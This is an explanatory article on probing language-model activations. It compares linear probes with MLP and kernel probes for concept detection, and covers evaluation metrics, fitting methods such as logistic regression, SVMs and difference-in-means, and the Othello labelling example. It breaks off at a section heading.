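# Do simple linear classifiers match elaborate probes at detecting concepts in model activations?

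## What is a probe, and what separates a simple one from an elaborate one?

A probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, to tell whether some concept is present in that text. The concept can be anything people can label, such as toxicity, a false statement or a request for help with a cyberattack. Training changes only the probe, not the network. Interpretability researchers have used probes for about a decade to study what networks compute, and companies have begun to use them as monitors because they need little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its results informed the probes Google DeepMind runs on its Gemini models to catch people misusing them for hacking.

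The simplest common design is the linear probe, whose score is a weighted sum of the network's activations plus a constant. More elaborate probes use small neural networks or kernel machines (classifiers that compare each new example with stored training examples), or read many layers at once. These take more effort to train, tune and run, so it matters whether they detect anything that a linear probe misses.

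### Layers, tokens and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. OLMo-2 7B, an open model that Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector.

OLMo-2 is a transformer, as are nearly all current language models. At every token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, an idea that comes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer takes the current vector, computes an update from it and from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds the update to the stream:

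new vector = old vector + output of the layer

An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. A 200-token text gives 200 × 32 = 6,400 activations in this model, or about 26 million numbers. Many of those numbers contain overlapping information, because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it.

A linear probe on one layer takes a single activation x and computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆ + b

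The probe has 4,096 weights and one constant, or 4,097 parameters, compared with 7.3 billion in the model. The weights define one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space. The score depends only on how far the activation lies along that direction, so activations that differ only in other directions get the same score.

### How to build one

To build a probe for toxicity, a researcher first collects toxic and harmless texts and labels them. This step is harder than it seems. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write training examples for a probe that detects high-stakes conversations. The first batch relied on a few telltale words, so a probe could have learned those words and ignored the stakes. They changed how they generated the texts, then discarded those that a simple word-counting classifier could sort.

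Next the builder runs the frozen model over every text and stores the activations. A text has many tokens and the linear probe takes one vector, so the builder needs a pooling rule, often just the mean over all tokens. A fitting procedure then adjusts the weights until toxic texts score high and harmless ones score low. (The usual procedures differ in what exactly they minimise.)

Careful builders split the texts into three parts. They use the training part to set the weights, and the validation part to choose everything else, including the layer, how strongly to penalise large weights, how to pool, and the threshold above which a text counts as toxic. They use the test part only for the final score. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation, which uses each slice of the data in turn as the validation set.

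The split matters a lot for probes because they usually have more parameters than training examples. In the smaller model that Reblitz-Richardson studied, each probe had 2,049 parameters and 64 training texts. At that ratio, some set of weights will almost always separate the training texts perfectly, even if the labels are random, so training accuracy carries almost no information.

Choosing a probe by its test-set score is a subtler problem. If someone fits a probe at each of 32 layers, scores all 32 on the test set and reports the best, that score is partly luck. This inflation is called selection optimism. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. The best of the 100 on the test set was often much better than the one they kept, so choosing by test score would have inflated their results.

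A test set can also differ in kind from the training data, which is called distribution shift. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on human-written material, including medical transcripts. A probe that does well on held-out examples from its training data may do badly on unfamiliar texts, which a monitor in use will encounter.

### Grading the scores

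A probe outputs scores, and there are several ways to turn them into one grade for the probe. Here are two invented probes, tested on the same five toxic and ten harmless texts.

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the toxic texts | 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60, 0.12 |
| Scores of the harmless texts | 0.90, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.55, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 |
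| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| F1 at threshold 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall at 10% false positives | 80% | 80% |
| Recall at 0% false positives | 20% | 80% |

AUROC is the probability that a random toxic text scores above a random harmless one. Five toxic and ten harmless texts make 50 pairs. In Probe A the toxic text at 0.95 beats all ten harmless texts, the next three beat nine each, and the one at 0.30 beats six, which makes 43 of 50, or 0.86. Coin-flipping gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. No threshold enters into it. (The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold slides from high to low.)

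F1 depends on the threshold for flagging a text. At 0.5, Probe A flags four toxic texts and one harmless one. Precision (the share of flagged texts that are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic texts that are flagged) are both 4/5. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.80 here. At a threshold of 0.8, the same probe flags two toxic texts and one harmless one, and F1 drops to 0.50. So a gap in F1 between two probes may come entirely from the threshold.

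F1 also depends on how rare the concept is. If there were 1,000 harmless texts with the same spread of scores, Probe A would raise 100 false alarms at threshold 0.5 alongside its four correct flags, and F1 would fall to about 0.07. AUROC would still be 0.86 because the ROC curve uses proportions within each class, as *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* explains.

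Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is closest to what a monitor's operator cares about. The operator decides how many false alarms are tolerable, sets the threshold accordingly, and measures what share of the toxic texts the probe still catches. If one harmless text in ten may trigger a false alarm, both probes catch four of the five toxic texts. If no false alarms are allowed, Probe A's threshold must be above 0.90 and it catches one toxic text, while Probe B still catches four. The two probes have the same score for every other grade in the table.

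This happens in practice too. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, yet on the test data it caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%. The best language model that they used as a classifier caught 55%. (Ten harmless texts cannot measure a 1% rate at all, since one false alarm is already 10%. It takes several hundred to get even a rough figure.)

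In statistical terms, the two probes in the table have curves that cross, so neither dominates. *Resolving power* (2023) describes how AUROC can then rank two classifiers one way while the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which puts more weight on the highest-scoring texts, ranks them the other way. Many practitioners consider AUPRC the better choice whenever positives are rare, but McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute that on theoretical grounds in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. No summary number removes the need to decide which errors matter more. Kramár and colleagues made that decision explicit by weighting the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks.

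### Three ways to make a probe elaborate

A designer can start with a linear probe on one layer's mean activation and independently change the form of the classifier, the number of layers it uses, or how it handles tokens.

One elaborate form of probe is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that computes intermediate numbers from the activation, sets the negative ones to zero and combines the rest. It can detect concepts that no weighted sum captures, such as one that is present when exactly one of two features is active. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares a logistic regression probe with an MLP of 128 hidden units on the same layer. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, an MLP of this size has about 525,000 parameters, 128 times as many as the linear probe.

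*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) uses stacking, with a separate linear classifier on each of 31 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and a logistic regression that takes the 31 scores as input. The detector has about 127,000 parameters, but it is still linear in the pooled activations because it takes a weighted sum of scores that are themselves weighted sums. If it beats a one-layer probe, the improvement can't come from nonlinearity.

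**Tokens.** Mean pooling weights every token equally, which works poorly if one toxic sentence sits in a long harmless document. Alternatives include using only the last token, taking the maximum over tokens, and attention pooling, in which the probe learns which tokens to weight heavily. Kramár and colleagues describe a detector that can behave quite differently from a mean-pooled linear probe even though it uses the same learned weights. It takes a running average of the per-token scores and reports the highest value.

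A probe that scores each token linearly may not score a whole text linearly, because that depends on how the token scores are combined. Averaging them keeps the final score linear, since it gives the same result as scoring the average activation. Combining them with a maximum or with attention makes the final score nonlinear. It seems best to call a probe linear when its score for a single activation is linear, and to name the pooling rule separately.

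Published probes often differ from simple ones in several ways at once. The attention probe of Kramár and colleagues passes every activation through an MLP before weighting the tokens, so it differs from a mean-pooled linear probe in both its form and how it combines tokens. If it performs better, the improvement could come from the MLP, the token weighting, or both. A recursive feature machine (a kernel classifier that repeatedly reweights its input directions) that uses every layer raises the same problem, because both the form of the classifier and the layers used have changed.

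### Two reasons to probe

Probes started out as measuring instruments. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the practice to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical properties. The phrase "linear classifier probes" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of a linear probe fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last of 16 blocks. The later layers could not add information about the image, but they made the information already in the input easier for a linear classifier to use.

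Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used nearly the same tool in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* to measure how much a concept affects a network's output. For the concept "striped", they trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped pictures from those of random pictures. They kept the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and named it a concept activation vector. They could then calculate how much the network's score for "zebra" would change if an activation moved slightly along that vector.

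A weak probe is an advantage for work of this kind. With enough capacity and data, a probe could learn to recognise toxicity by itself from almost any faithful encoding of the text, so its success would reveal little about the model. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) makes this objection to unrestricted nonlinear probes but accepts some restricted nonlinear families as legitimate. Researchers have devised control tasks with random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise. A linear probe also gives researchers a single direction to compare with others, as Reblitz-Richardson did with six moral concepts, whereas an MLP does not.

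Belinkov reports that Pimentel and colleagues disagree, arguing that anyone who wants the best estimate of how much information a layer holds should use the most complex probe available. Both sides can be right, because the amount of information and the ease of reading it are different quantities. A successful probe of either kind doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe found. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) repeat this caution in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*.

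Most of these concerns don't apply when the goal is detection. Someone who wants to catch cyberattack requests can accept a probe that does part of the computation itself, or a feature the model doesn't use, as long as the detector keeps working on new traffic. They would choose a probe by its error rates and running cost. If an MLP makes fewer errors on fresh test data, it detects better, and its expressiveness is no reason to discount its score. Nor is a linear probe's interpretability evidence that it detects as well.

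### What it would mean to match

*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for image models, describes its best linear probes as comparable to nonlinear ones. The nonlinear probes performed better slightly more often across concepts, but the difference was not statistically significant. We can't tell from the p-value alone whether the probes perform equally well or there were too few concepts to detect a difference.

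A usable definition of "match" has to fix the concepts, training data, test data, metric, and budgets for tuning and computation before anyone looks at results. It also needs a margin, the smallest difference in score that would change someone's choice of probe. The linear probe matches if the confidence interval for the elaborate probe's score minus the linear probe's score, measured on the same test texts, lies entirely below the margin.

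With a margin of 0.01 in AUROC, a confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.006 for the elaborate probe's advantage establishes a match. An interval from −0.01 to 0.04 does not, even though the difference is not statistically significant, because the elaborate probe might be better by four times the margin. If the whole interval is above 0.01, the elaborate probe is better by enough to matter. A match on average across many concepts is also a weaker claim than a match on each one, because a linear probe could tie on nineteen concepts, fail badly on the twentieth, and still have a similar mean.

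## Do logistic regression, support vector machines and difference-in-means give different detectors?

Builders commonly use five methods to find a linear probe's weights. The resulting probes have the same form and take the same amount of compute to run, but their weights can point in quite different directions. The size of the difference depends mostly on the number of training texts, how the activations vary within each class, and how strongly the builder penalises large weights.

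### Five ways to choose the weights

Let x be an activation, y its label (+1 if the concept is present, −1 if it is absent) and s = w·x + b its score, where w·x is the weighted sum. The signed score of a training text is m = y × s. It is positive when s has the correct sign, and it increases with the activation's distance from the boundary on the correct side.

| Method | How it sets the weights w |
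|---|---|
| Logistic regression | minimise the sum of log(1 + e^(−m)) over the training texts, plus λ‖w‖² |
| Linear support vector machine (SVM) | minimise the sum of max(0, 1 − m), the hinge loss, plus λ‖w‖² |
| Ridge regression | minimise the sum of (1 − m)², plus λ‖w‖² |
| Difference-in-means | w = μ₊ − μ₋ |
| Linear discriminant analysis | w = S⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) |

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and λ sets the penalty on long ones. μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the positive and negative texts. S is the covariance matrix within a class, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. (Textbooks usually write the error in ridge regression as (y − s)². With labels of ±1 that equals (1 − m)².)

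The first three methods treat easy and hard texts differently. A text with m = 5 is correctly classified by a wide margin, and adds 0.007 to the logistic loss, nothing to the hinge loss and 16 to the squared loss. A badly misclassified text with m = −5 adds about 5, 6 and 36 respectively. Because the squared loss penalises even texts that are well on the right side, ridge regression may move the boundary to reduce their error. In an SVM, only the texts with m of 1 or less, the support vectors, affect the weights. An SVM is therefore sensitive to the hardest texts, which in a small training set may be the mislabelled ones. In logistic regression, every text has some influence, which fades as m grows.

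Difference-in-means needs no optimisation. It is sensitive to a few activations with extreme values, because they shift the average, and to the choice of negative texts. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe a variant that averages only the positive activations, so that a random choice of negatives can't affect the direction. However, the resulting vector also contains whatever all texts have in common, which subtracting the negative mean would remove.

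Linear discriminant analysis corrects the difference in means for correlated noise, but it requires estimating and inverting the covariance matrix S. For activation vectors with 4,096 entries, S has about 8.4 million distinct numbers. An estimate from a few hundred texts has no inverse, so a builder has to regularize it first by adding another matrix to it.

AUROC depends only on the direction of the weight vector w, while F1 also depends on the constant b. Difference-in-means doesn't supply b, so the builder has to pick it, for example by putting the boundary halfway between the two class averages.

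### A case where they disagree

Suppose an activation has only two entries. The average activation is (1, 0) for positive texts and (−1, 0) for negative texts. Within each class, both entries are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation 0.8.

Difference-in-means gives the direction (1, 0), so the probe scores each example by its first entry and doesn't use the second. The class averages differ by 2 on this score, and each class has a standard deviation of 1. For normal distributions, the AUROC is Φ(gap / (√2 × standard deviation)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so here it is Φ(1.41) = 0.92.

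The second entry has the same average in both classes, so it's useless by itself. But it's correlated with the noise in the first entry, so subtracting 0.8 times the second entry from the first removes much of that noise. Linear discriminant analysis gives this direction, (1, −0.8). The gap between the averages is still 2, while the variance falls to 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36 and the standard deviation to 0.6. The AUROC is Φ(2.36) = 0.99. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall rises from 37% to 84%.

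With plenty of data and a light penalty, logistic regression, the SVM and ridge regression would all approach (1, −0.8) here too. Among scores with the same gap between the two classes, the one with the least noise minimises all three losses. Difference-in-means would not approach (1, −0.8), even with more data.

The advantage holds only when the noise has the same correlations in the test data as in the training data. The next table gives the AUROC of the same two directions on test data with different correlations.

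| Direction | Correlation 0.8, as in training | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means, (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Discriminant, (1, −0.8) | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Difference-in-means is a cruder method, but it is worth keeping in a comparison, especially when the test texts come from a different source than the training texts. It was among the best detectors in AxBench, a benchmark of methods for detecting and steering concepts.

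Adding a constant c to every diagonal entry of S before inverting it gives a continuous range of directions between the discriminant and the difference in means. In this example, the direction becomes proportional to (1 + c, −0.8). At c = 1 that is (1, −0.4), with an AUROC of 0.975, and as c grows the direction approaches (1, 0), the difference in means. Ridge regression produces the same range, with c equal to λ divided by the number of training texts, as long as the penalty excludes b. So "ridge regression" without a stated λ could mean almost any direction in that range.

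### More dimensions than examples

A linear probe can separate a small training set whatever the labels, because it has more weights than there are prompts to fit. If a probe is trained on 64 prompts whose activations have 4,096 entries each, requiring w·x = y on every prompt gives 64 equations in 4,096 unknowns. As long as no activation is a weighted sum of the others, these equations always have a solution, with 4,032 degrees of freedom left over.

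Separation remains likely with more than 64 texts, and even with more than 4,096. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, cite a theorem by Thomas Cover showing that, under mild assumptions on the data, separation is very likely while the dimension exceeds half the number of examples. For 4,096 entries, that means up to roughly 8,000 texts.

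On separable data, logistic regression without a penalty has no best weights, since doubling a separating w doubles every m and lowers the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts this with least squares, which has finite solutions. Gradient descent on the logistic loss makes w grow longer forever, but Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that its direction converges to that of the hard-margin SVM, the separator with the largest possible distance to the nearest training text (its margin).

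Once every m is large, a text's effect on the weights is proportional to about e^(−m), so a text at m = 20 has about 22,000 times less effect than one at m = 10. Only the texts closest to the boundary still matter, and w grows as a weighted sum of them, which is the form of an SVM solution.

In practice, a probe may stop well short of this limit. After t steps, the training loss falls roughly as 1/t, but the distance to the SVM direction falls only as 1/log t, so halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million. The result also depends on the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues ran Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, for two million passes on a small artificial dataset, and it did not reach the maximum-margin direction. The treatment of the constant b matters too. If the builder handles it by appending a 1 to every activation,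 gradient descent minimises ‖w‖² + b², which gives a slightly different boundary from the standard SVM.

Least squares gives the same weights as the SVM under stricter conditions. Many weight vectors w satisfy w·x = y on all the training texts, and the minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest of them. The hard-margin SVM is the shortest w for which y(w·x) is at least 1 on every training text, while the interpolator needs it to equal 1. The two coincide when every training text is a support vector. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu, 2020) gives an exact test for this in classifiers without a constant. The test uses K⁻¹y, where K is the matrix of dot products between all pairs of training activations. If each entry of K⁻¹y has the same sign as the corresponding label, the two methods give identical weights. For 64 prompts K is only 64 × 64,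 so anyone with the activations can run this check in well under a second.

Ardeshir and colleagues found that when the entries are independent normal variables with equal variance, the test goes sharply from usually failing to usually succeeding as the dimension passes 2n ln n, where n is the number of examples. For 64 prompts that threshold is about 532, far below 4,096. By the same formula, 4,096 dimensions would be enough for around 350 prompts.

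Activations can vary more in some directions than in others, and this matters more than the number of entries. Hsu and colleagues replace the dimension with two effective dimensions. The more demanding one is the total variance divided by the variance in the strongest direction. Their theorem requires it to be well above n ln n, where n is the number of prompts. For 64 prompts, n ln n is 266. If the strongest direction held 5% of the variance, this effective dimension would be only 20.

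They illustrate the point with 32 training points and 32,769 features. In one version, the two effective dimensions are about 108 and 22, all 32 points are support vectors, and the SVM and the interpolator are the same function. This version falls short of the theorem's n ln n, so the two can match even when the theorem's condition isn't met. In the other version, the effective dimensions are about 3 and 2, only 18 points are support vectors, and the two functions visibly differ. Kaushik, McRae and colleagues (2023), in *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs*, extend the equivalence to kernel SVMs and to more kinds of features.

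Difference-in-means can also give nearly the same direction as the interpolator. If the training activations are nearly perpendicular to one another and similar in length, K is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. The interpolator then points in nearly the same direction as the sum of the positive activations minus the sum of the negative ones, which is the difference-in-means direction when the classes are equal in size. For 64 random activations with equal variance in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between the two directions is about 0.99. Strong shared directions in real activations would make the two differ, for the same reason that they make the SVM differ from the interpolator.

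These results explain why the methods agree, but they would also hold for random labels, so a shared direction can still be a poor detector on new texts.

### What regularisation and early stopping change

Most people fit logistic regression with a penalty, so the maximum-margin result only partly applies. Soudry and colleagues cite earlier work by Rosset and colleagues showing that the penalised solution approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty strength λ shrinks to zero. For any fixed λ, it generally isn't a maximum-margin solution.

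At the opposite extreme, a very large λ holds the weights near zero. Every text then has nearly the same m and the same pull, so for equal class sizes the direction of w approaches the difference in means. The same is true of the SVM and ridge regression. Early stopping has a similar effect. The first gradient step from w = 0 points exactly along the difference in means (again for equal class sizes), and later steps depend increasingly on the texts nearest the boundary. A logistic probe can therefore lie anywhere between difference-in-means and the hard-margin SVM, depending on the penalty and on when training stops. If a study reports a gap between logistic regression and an SVM, the cause may be that the two were trained with different penalties.

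The effect of the penalty also depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying all of them by 10 has the same effect as making λ 100 times smaller. A fixed λ therefore gives a weaker penalty at layers with larger activations, which confounds comparisons between layers. Standardising the activations or tuning λ at each layer avoids this.

For a probe graded by AUROC, it makes sense to choose when to stop training by watching validation AUROC, rather than following the usual practice of stopping when validation loss starts to rise. On separable data, validation loss can rise while the error rate is still improving. If the limiting direction misclassifies even one validation text, the growing weights keep increasing the loss on that text, and the total validation loss eventually rises without end. Soudry and colleagues saw this pattern in an image network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard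 set of small photographs. Between passes 50 and 4,000, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They advise watching the error rate instead of the loss.

### Few direct tests on language models

Direct comparisons of SVMs and logistic regression on language model activations are hard to find, even in work from 2025 and 2026. Researchers tend to pick one classifier and study other questions.

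*A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models* (Maheswaran and Desarkar, 2026) is a typical case. It mentions SVMs as one option for a probe but uses logistic regression, fitted separately at each layer of five Llama and Gemma models to the activation of the last token. The penalty is the same at every layer (C = 1, where C is the inverse of its strength). The paper also derives one direction per emotion with an unsupervised method, from at most 200 pairs of texts. The reported accuracies don't show which approach detects emotions better, because the two are tested on different tasks. The logistic probe chooses among six emotions, where guessing gives about 17%, while the single directions are used to pick which of two texts expresses the emotion, where guessing gives 50%.

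Their results suggest how much choices other than the classifier can matter. With the same classifier and settings, the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B reached an accuracy of 0.57 on Twitter posts when the prompt contained only the post, and 0.81 when it also asked the model to identify the emotion.

There is some evidence that the choice of loss matters among linear methods. A study that tested a recursive feature machine on seven benchmarks reported a gap between its linear regression and logistic regression baselines. In theory, logistic regression and a linear SVM should usually give similar detectors when there are a few hundred texts, each activation vector has thousands of entries, and the penalty is well tuned for each method. There is less reason to expect this with noisy labels and many more texts, because the data are then no longer separable and the shapes of the two losses start to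 matter. Both predictions still need to be tested on activations.

### Regions instead of directions

Every method so far produces a single direction, so it works only if the concept increases along some direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that nothing in a network's training guarantees this. They make this argument against the concept activation vector of Kim and colleagues.

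Their example is an image classifier that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its last layer is linear, so training pushes the activations of the four classes apart until linear boundaries can separate them. Stripes are not one of the classes. Suppose the activations have two entries, with tigers near (1, 1), zebras near (−1, −1), lions near (1, −1) and cows near (−1, 1). A linear boundary can separate any one animal from the other three. But for any linear score with constant term b, the scores at the tiger and zebra points add up to 2b, and so do the scores at the lion and cow points. No linear score can therefore be positive at both striped animals' points and negative at the other two. The difference in means can't detect stripes either, because the striped and unstriped averages are both near (0, 0).

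A kernel SVM handles this case by measuring closeness to stored examples. With the Gaussian kernel that Crabbé and van der Schaar use, the closeness of activations h and h′ is

k(h, h′) = exp(−γ²‖h − h′‖²)

which is 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by γ. A simple detector would take the average closeness to the positive examples minus the average closeness to the negative ones. They call this the concept density. With one stored example per animal and γ = 1, it is 0.48 at the tiger and zebra points and −0.48 at the lion and cow points, so the sign alone detects stripes.

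The density needs every stored example each time it runs. An SVM with the same kernel keeps only the support vectors and learns a weight for each:

score(h) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(h, hᵢ) + b

The concept activation region is the part of activation space where the SVM predicts the concept is present. It can consist of several separate clusters, whereas a linear probe always splits the space in two.

The example depends on all four animals lying in one plane. If a third entry in the activations moved one animal out of that plane, a linear boundary could separate any grouping of the four. An activation with thousands of entries has far more dimensions than this requires, although a network might not use them for the concept in question.

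Crabbé and van der Schaar compared the two kinds of classifier on three datasets: handwritten digits (4 concepts, such as whether the digit contains a loop), heartbeat recordings (4 concepts defined by cardiologists) and photographs of birds (112 concepts, such as wing colour). For each concept and layer, they trained on 200 positive and 200 negative examples and tested on 50 held-out examples of each. They repeated this ten times with fresh samples for the digits and heartbeats. They report that the kernel SVM was substantially more accurate overall, especially in the later layers.

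On bird photographs, the kernel SVM averaged 89% (±1) at the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, and the linear classifier averaged 87% (±1). At the same layer of an Inception-v3 network, the kernel SVM averaged 93%, and its lead over the linear classifier was larger. Tuning the kernel and the penalty did not change the 93%. The linear classifier used stochastic gradient descent with one fixed setting, and the paper describes no similar tuning for it, so part of the gap could come from fitting it poorly.

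The later layers of the smaller networks also favour a kernel. The last hidden layers of the digit network have 10 and 5 entries, and the last hidden layer of the heartbeat network has 32. With 400 training examples in so few dimensions, a linear boundary may not exist. Crabbé and van der Schaar give the same explanation for why the linear classifier does worse there. A probe on 4,096 entries is in the opposite situation. The bird networks are closer to it, with 2,048 entries at the layer in question, and the kernel's advantage at that layer of the ResNet was two percentage points.

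On the bird data, the share of a class's examples that fall inside the concept region correlates at 0.86 with the true share, against 0.52 for the score based on concept activation vectors. But the vector-based score measures how often moving along the concept direction would raise the network's output for that class, not how common the concept is. Its lower correlation is therefore weak evidence about detection.

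In another experiment, they trained a small network to predict deaths from prostate cancer and then looked for the five grades doctors use to rate the disease, which the network had never received as inputs. A linear boundary was enough here, as an SVM with a linear kernel recognised the grades with 90% to 100% accuracy.

Their only test on text used a small convolutional network that classifies film reviews. A kernel SVM detected sentences containing positive adjectives with 87% accuracy on 60 held-out sentences, but they give no linear result for comparison. All the negative examples came from a collection of poems, so the classifier may have learned to recognise poetry. They leave large language models to future work.

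## When does a nonlinear classifier beat a linear one on the same layer?

A nonlinear probe can detect a concept that depends on how features combine, even when no weighted sum of those features can detect it. In practice, it beats a linear probe only if the combination occurs often in the test texts and there are enough labelled examples to learn it. On harmful prompts, the best-documented safety case, nonlinear probes have scored about one F1 point higher. The best-known large gap was in a model that plays the board game Othello, and it disappeared when researchers changed the labels.

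### What a weighted sum cannot separate

Suppose a company wants to detect when its assistant replies in the wrong language, and all its users write in English or French. One activation entry, x₁, is 1 if the question is in French and 0 otherwise. Another, x₂, encodes the reply's language the same way. The languages mismatch when exactly one of the two entries is 1, a pattern called exclusive or. The striped animals in Crabbé and van der Schaar's work had the same geometry.

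| Question | Reply | x₁ | x₂ | Mismatch | x₁ + x₂ | (x₁ − x₂)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| French | English | 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| English | French | 0 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| French | French | 1 | 1 | no | 2 | 0 |

If the four cases are equally common, every linear probe on these two entries has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. With weights w₁ and w₂, the mismatches score w₁ and w₂, and the matches score 0 and w₁ + w₂. A positive w₁ puts the first mismatch above the all-English case, but it puts the all-French case above the second mismatch. A negative w₁ reverses both comparisons. The same holds for w₂, so the probe always ranks two of the four mismatch-match pairs correctly. Accuracy can hide this failure, because flagging every text with x₁ + x₂ above 0.5 is right in three of the four cases.

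When a concept means that exactly one of two features is active, a linear classifier's disadvantage depends on how often both are active together. If the features are independent and each is active in 10% of texts, then 81% of texts have neither, 18% have exactly one and 1% have both. The sum x₁ + x₂ misranks only the texts with both, so its AUROC is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. A nonlinear probe could improve on that by only about 0.01.

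The network may also have already computed the combination. If a third entry x₃ is 1 when both languages are French and 0 otherwise, the weighted sum x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ detects mismatches perfectly. Such an entry might appear only at a later layer, so a linear probe could fail at layer 10 and succeed at layer 20, while a nonlinear probe succeeds at both. In that case, someone who can choose the layer gains nothing from the nonlinear probe. Beating a linear probe at one fixed layer is therefore weaker evidence for using a nonlinear probe than beating the best linear probe from any layer.

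A linear probe can still work when a concept needs more than one direction. If a network placed the seven days of the week around a circle, a straight line could separate the adjacent days Saturday and Sunday from the rest, but it couldn't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four.

### The two-layer perceptron

The usual nonlinear probe is an MLP with one hidden layer, also known as a two-layer perceptron because it has two layers of weights:

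score = v · max(0, Wx + a) + c

Each row of W gives one weighted sum of the activation's entries. The maximum sets negative sums to zero, and v weights what remains. With 4,096 entries in the activation and 256 hidden units, W has 1,048,576 weights. The 256 constants in a, the 256 weights in v and the constant c bring the total to 1,049,089 parameters, compared with 4,097 for the linear probe.

A probe with two hidden units can detect the language mismatch. The score max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) − 0.5 is positive for mismatches and negative for matches. Two hidden units can also reproduce any linear probe with score s, because max(0, s) − max(0, −s) = s.

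An MLP can represent everything a linear probe can. If it scores lower on test data, the cause must be the training: too few examples for its parameters, a poorly chosen penalty or learning rate, or an optimiser that stopped at a poor solution. A lower score is therefore weak evidence about how the network encodes the concept. It still matters to someone choosing a detector, because they have to train the probe on the data available.

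### Othello and the choice of label

Li and colleagues (2022) studied a small transformer that predicted the legal next moves in an Othello game from only the list of moves so far. They trained probes on its activations to classify each square as empty, black or white. Nonlinear probes recovered the board, while linear probes were far less accurate. Editing the activations to change the recovered board also changed the network's predictions, so the network was using something close to what the nonlinear probes had found.

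Linear probes sufficed once Nanda and colleagues (2023) relabelled the squares as empty, mine or yours, where "mine" means held by the player about to move. Before that, the board state had looked like a clear case of a concept that networks encode nonlinearly.

The two sets of labels contain the same information once you know whose turn it is, and exclusive or explains why "black" was so much harder than "mine" for a linear probe. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is mine when its colour matches the player to move, so m = c × t is +1 for mine and −1 for yours. Multiplying both sides by t gives c = m × t. If the network has one direction for m and another for t, a linear probe can read "mine" from the first, but "black" is the product of the two, which a weighted sum can't compute. The probe for mismatched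 languages had the same problem.

This also suggests that two linear probes, one for each player's turn, could replace the MLP for reading colour. When black is to move, m and c are equal, so a linear probe trained only on those positions would learn colour easily. With white to move, the same probe would take black discs for white ones and the reverse, so those positions would need the second probe. A rule could switch between the two because it is always known whose turn it is.

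The Othello gap was therefore real for the original labels, but it arose because the researchers' categories differed from the ones the network used to represent the board. If the network had stored absolute colours instead, a linear probe would have detected "black" easily and struggled with "mine".

Someone building a monitor can change how the labels describe its target, even when the target itself is fixed. If a concept depends on who is speaking or on whether two things agree, it makes sense to train a linear probe for each part and combine their outputs before concluding that detecting the concept requires an MLP. For the language mismatch, one probe would identify the language of the question, another would identify the language of the reply, and a final step would check whether they differ.

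### Layer by layer in language models

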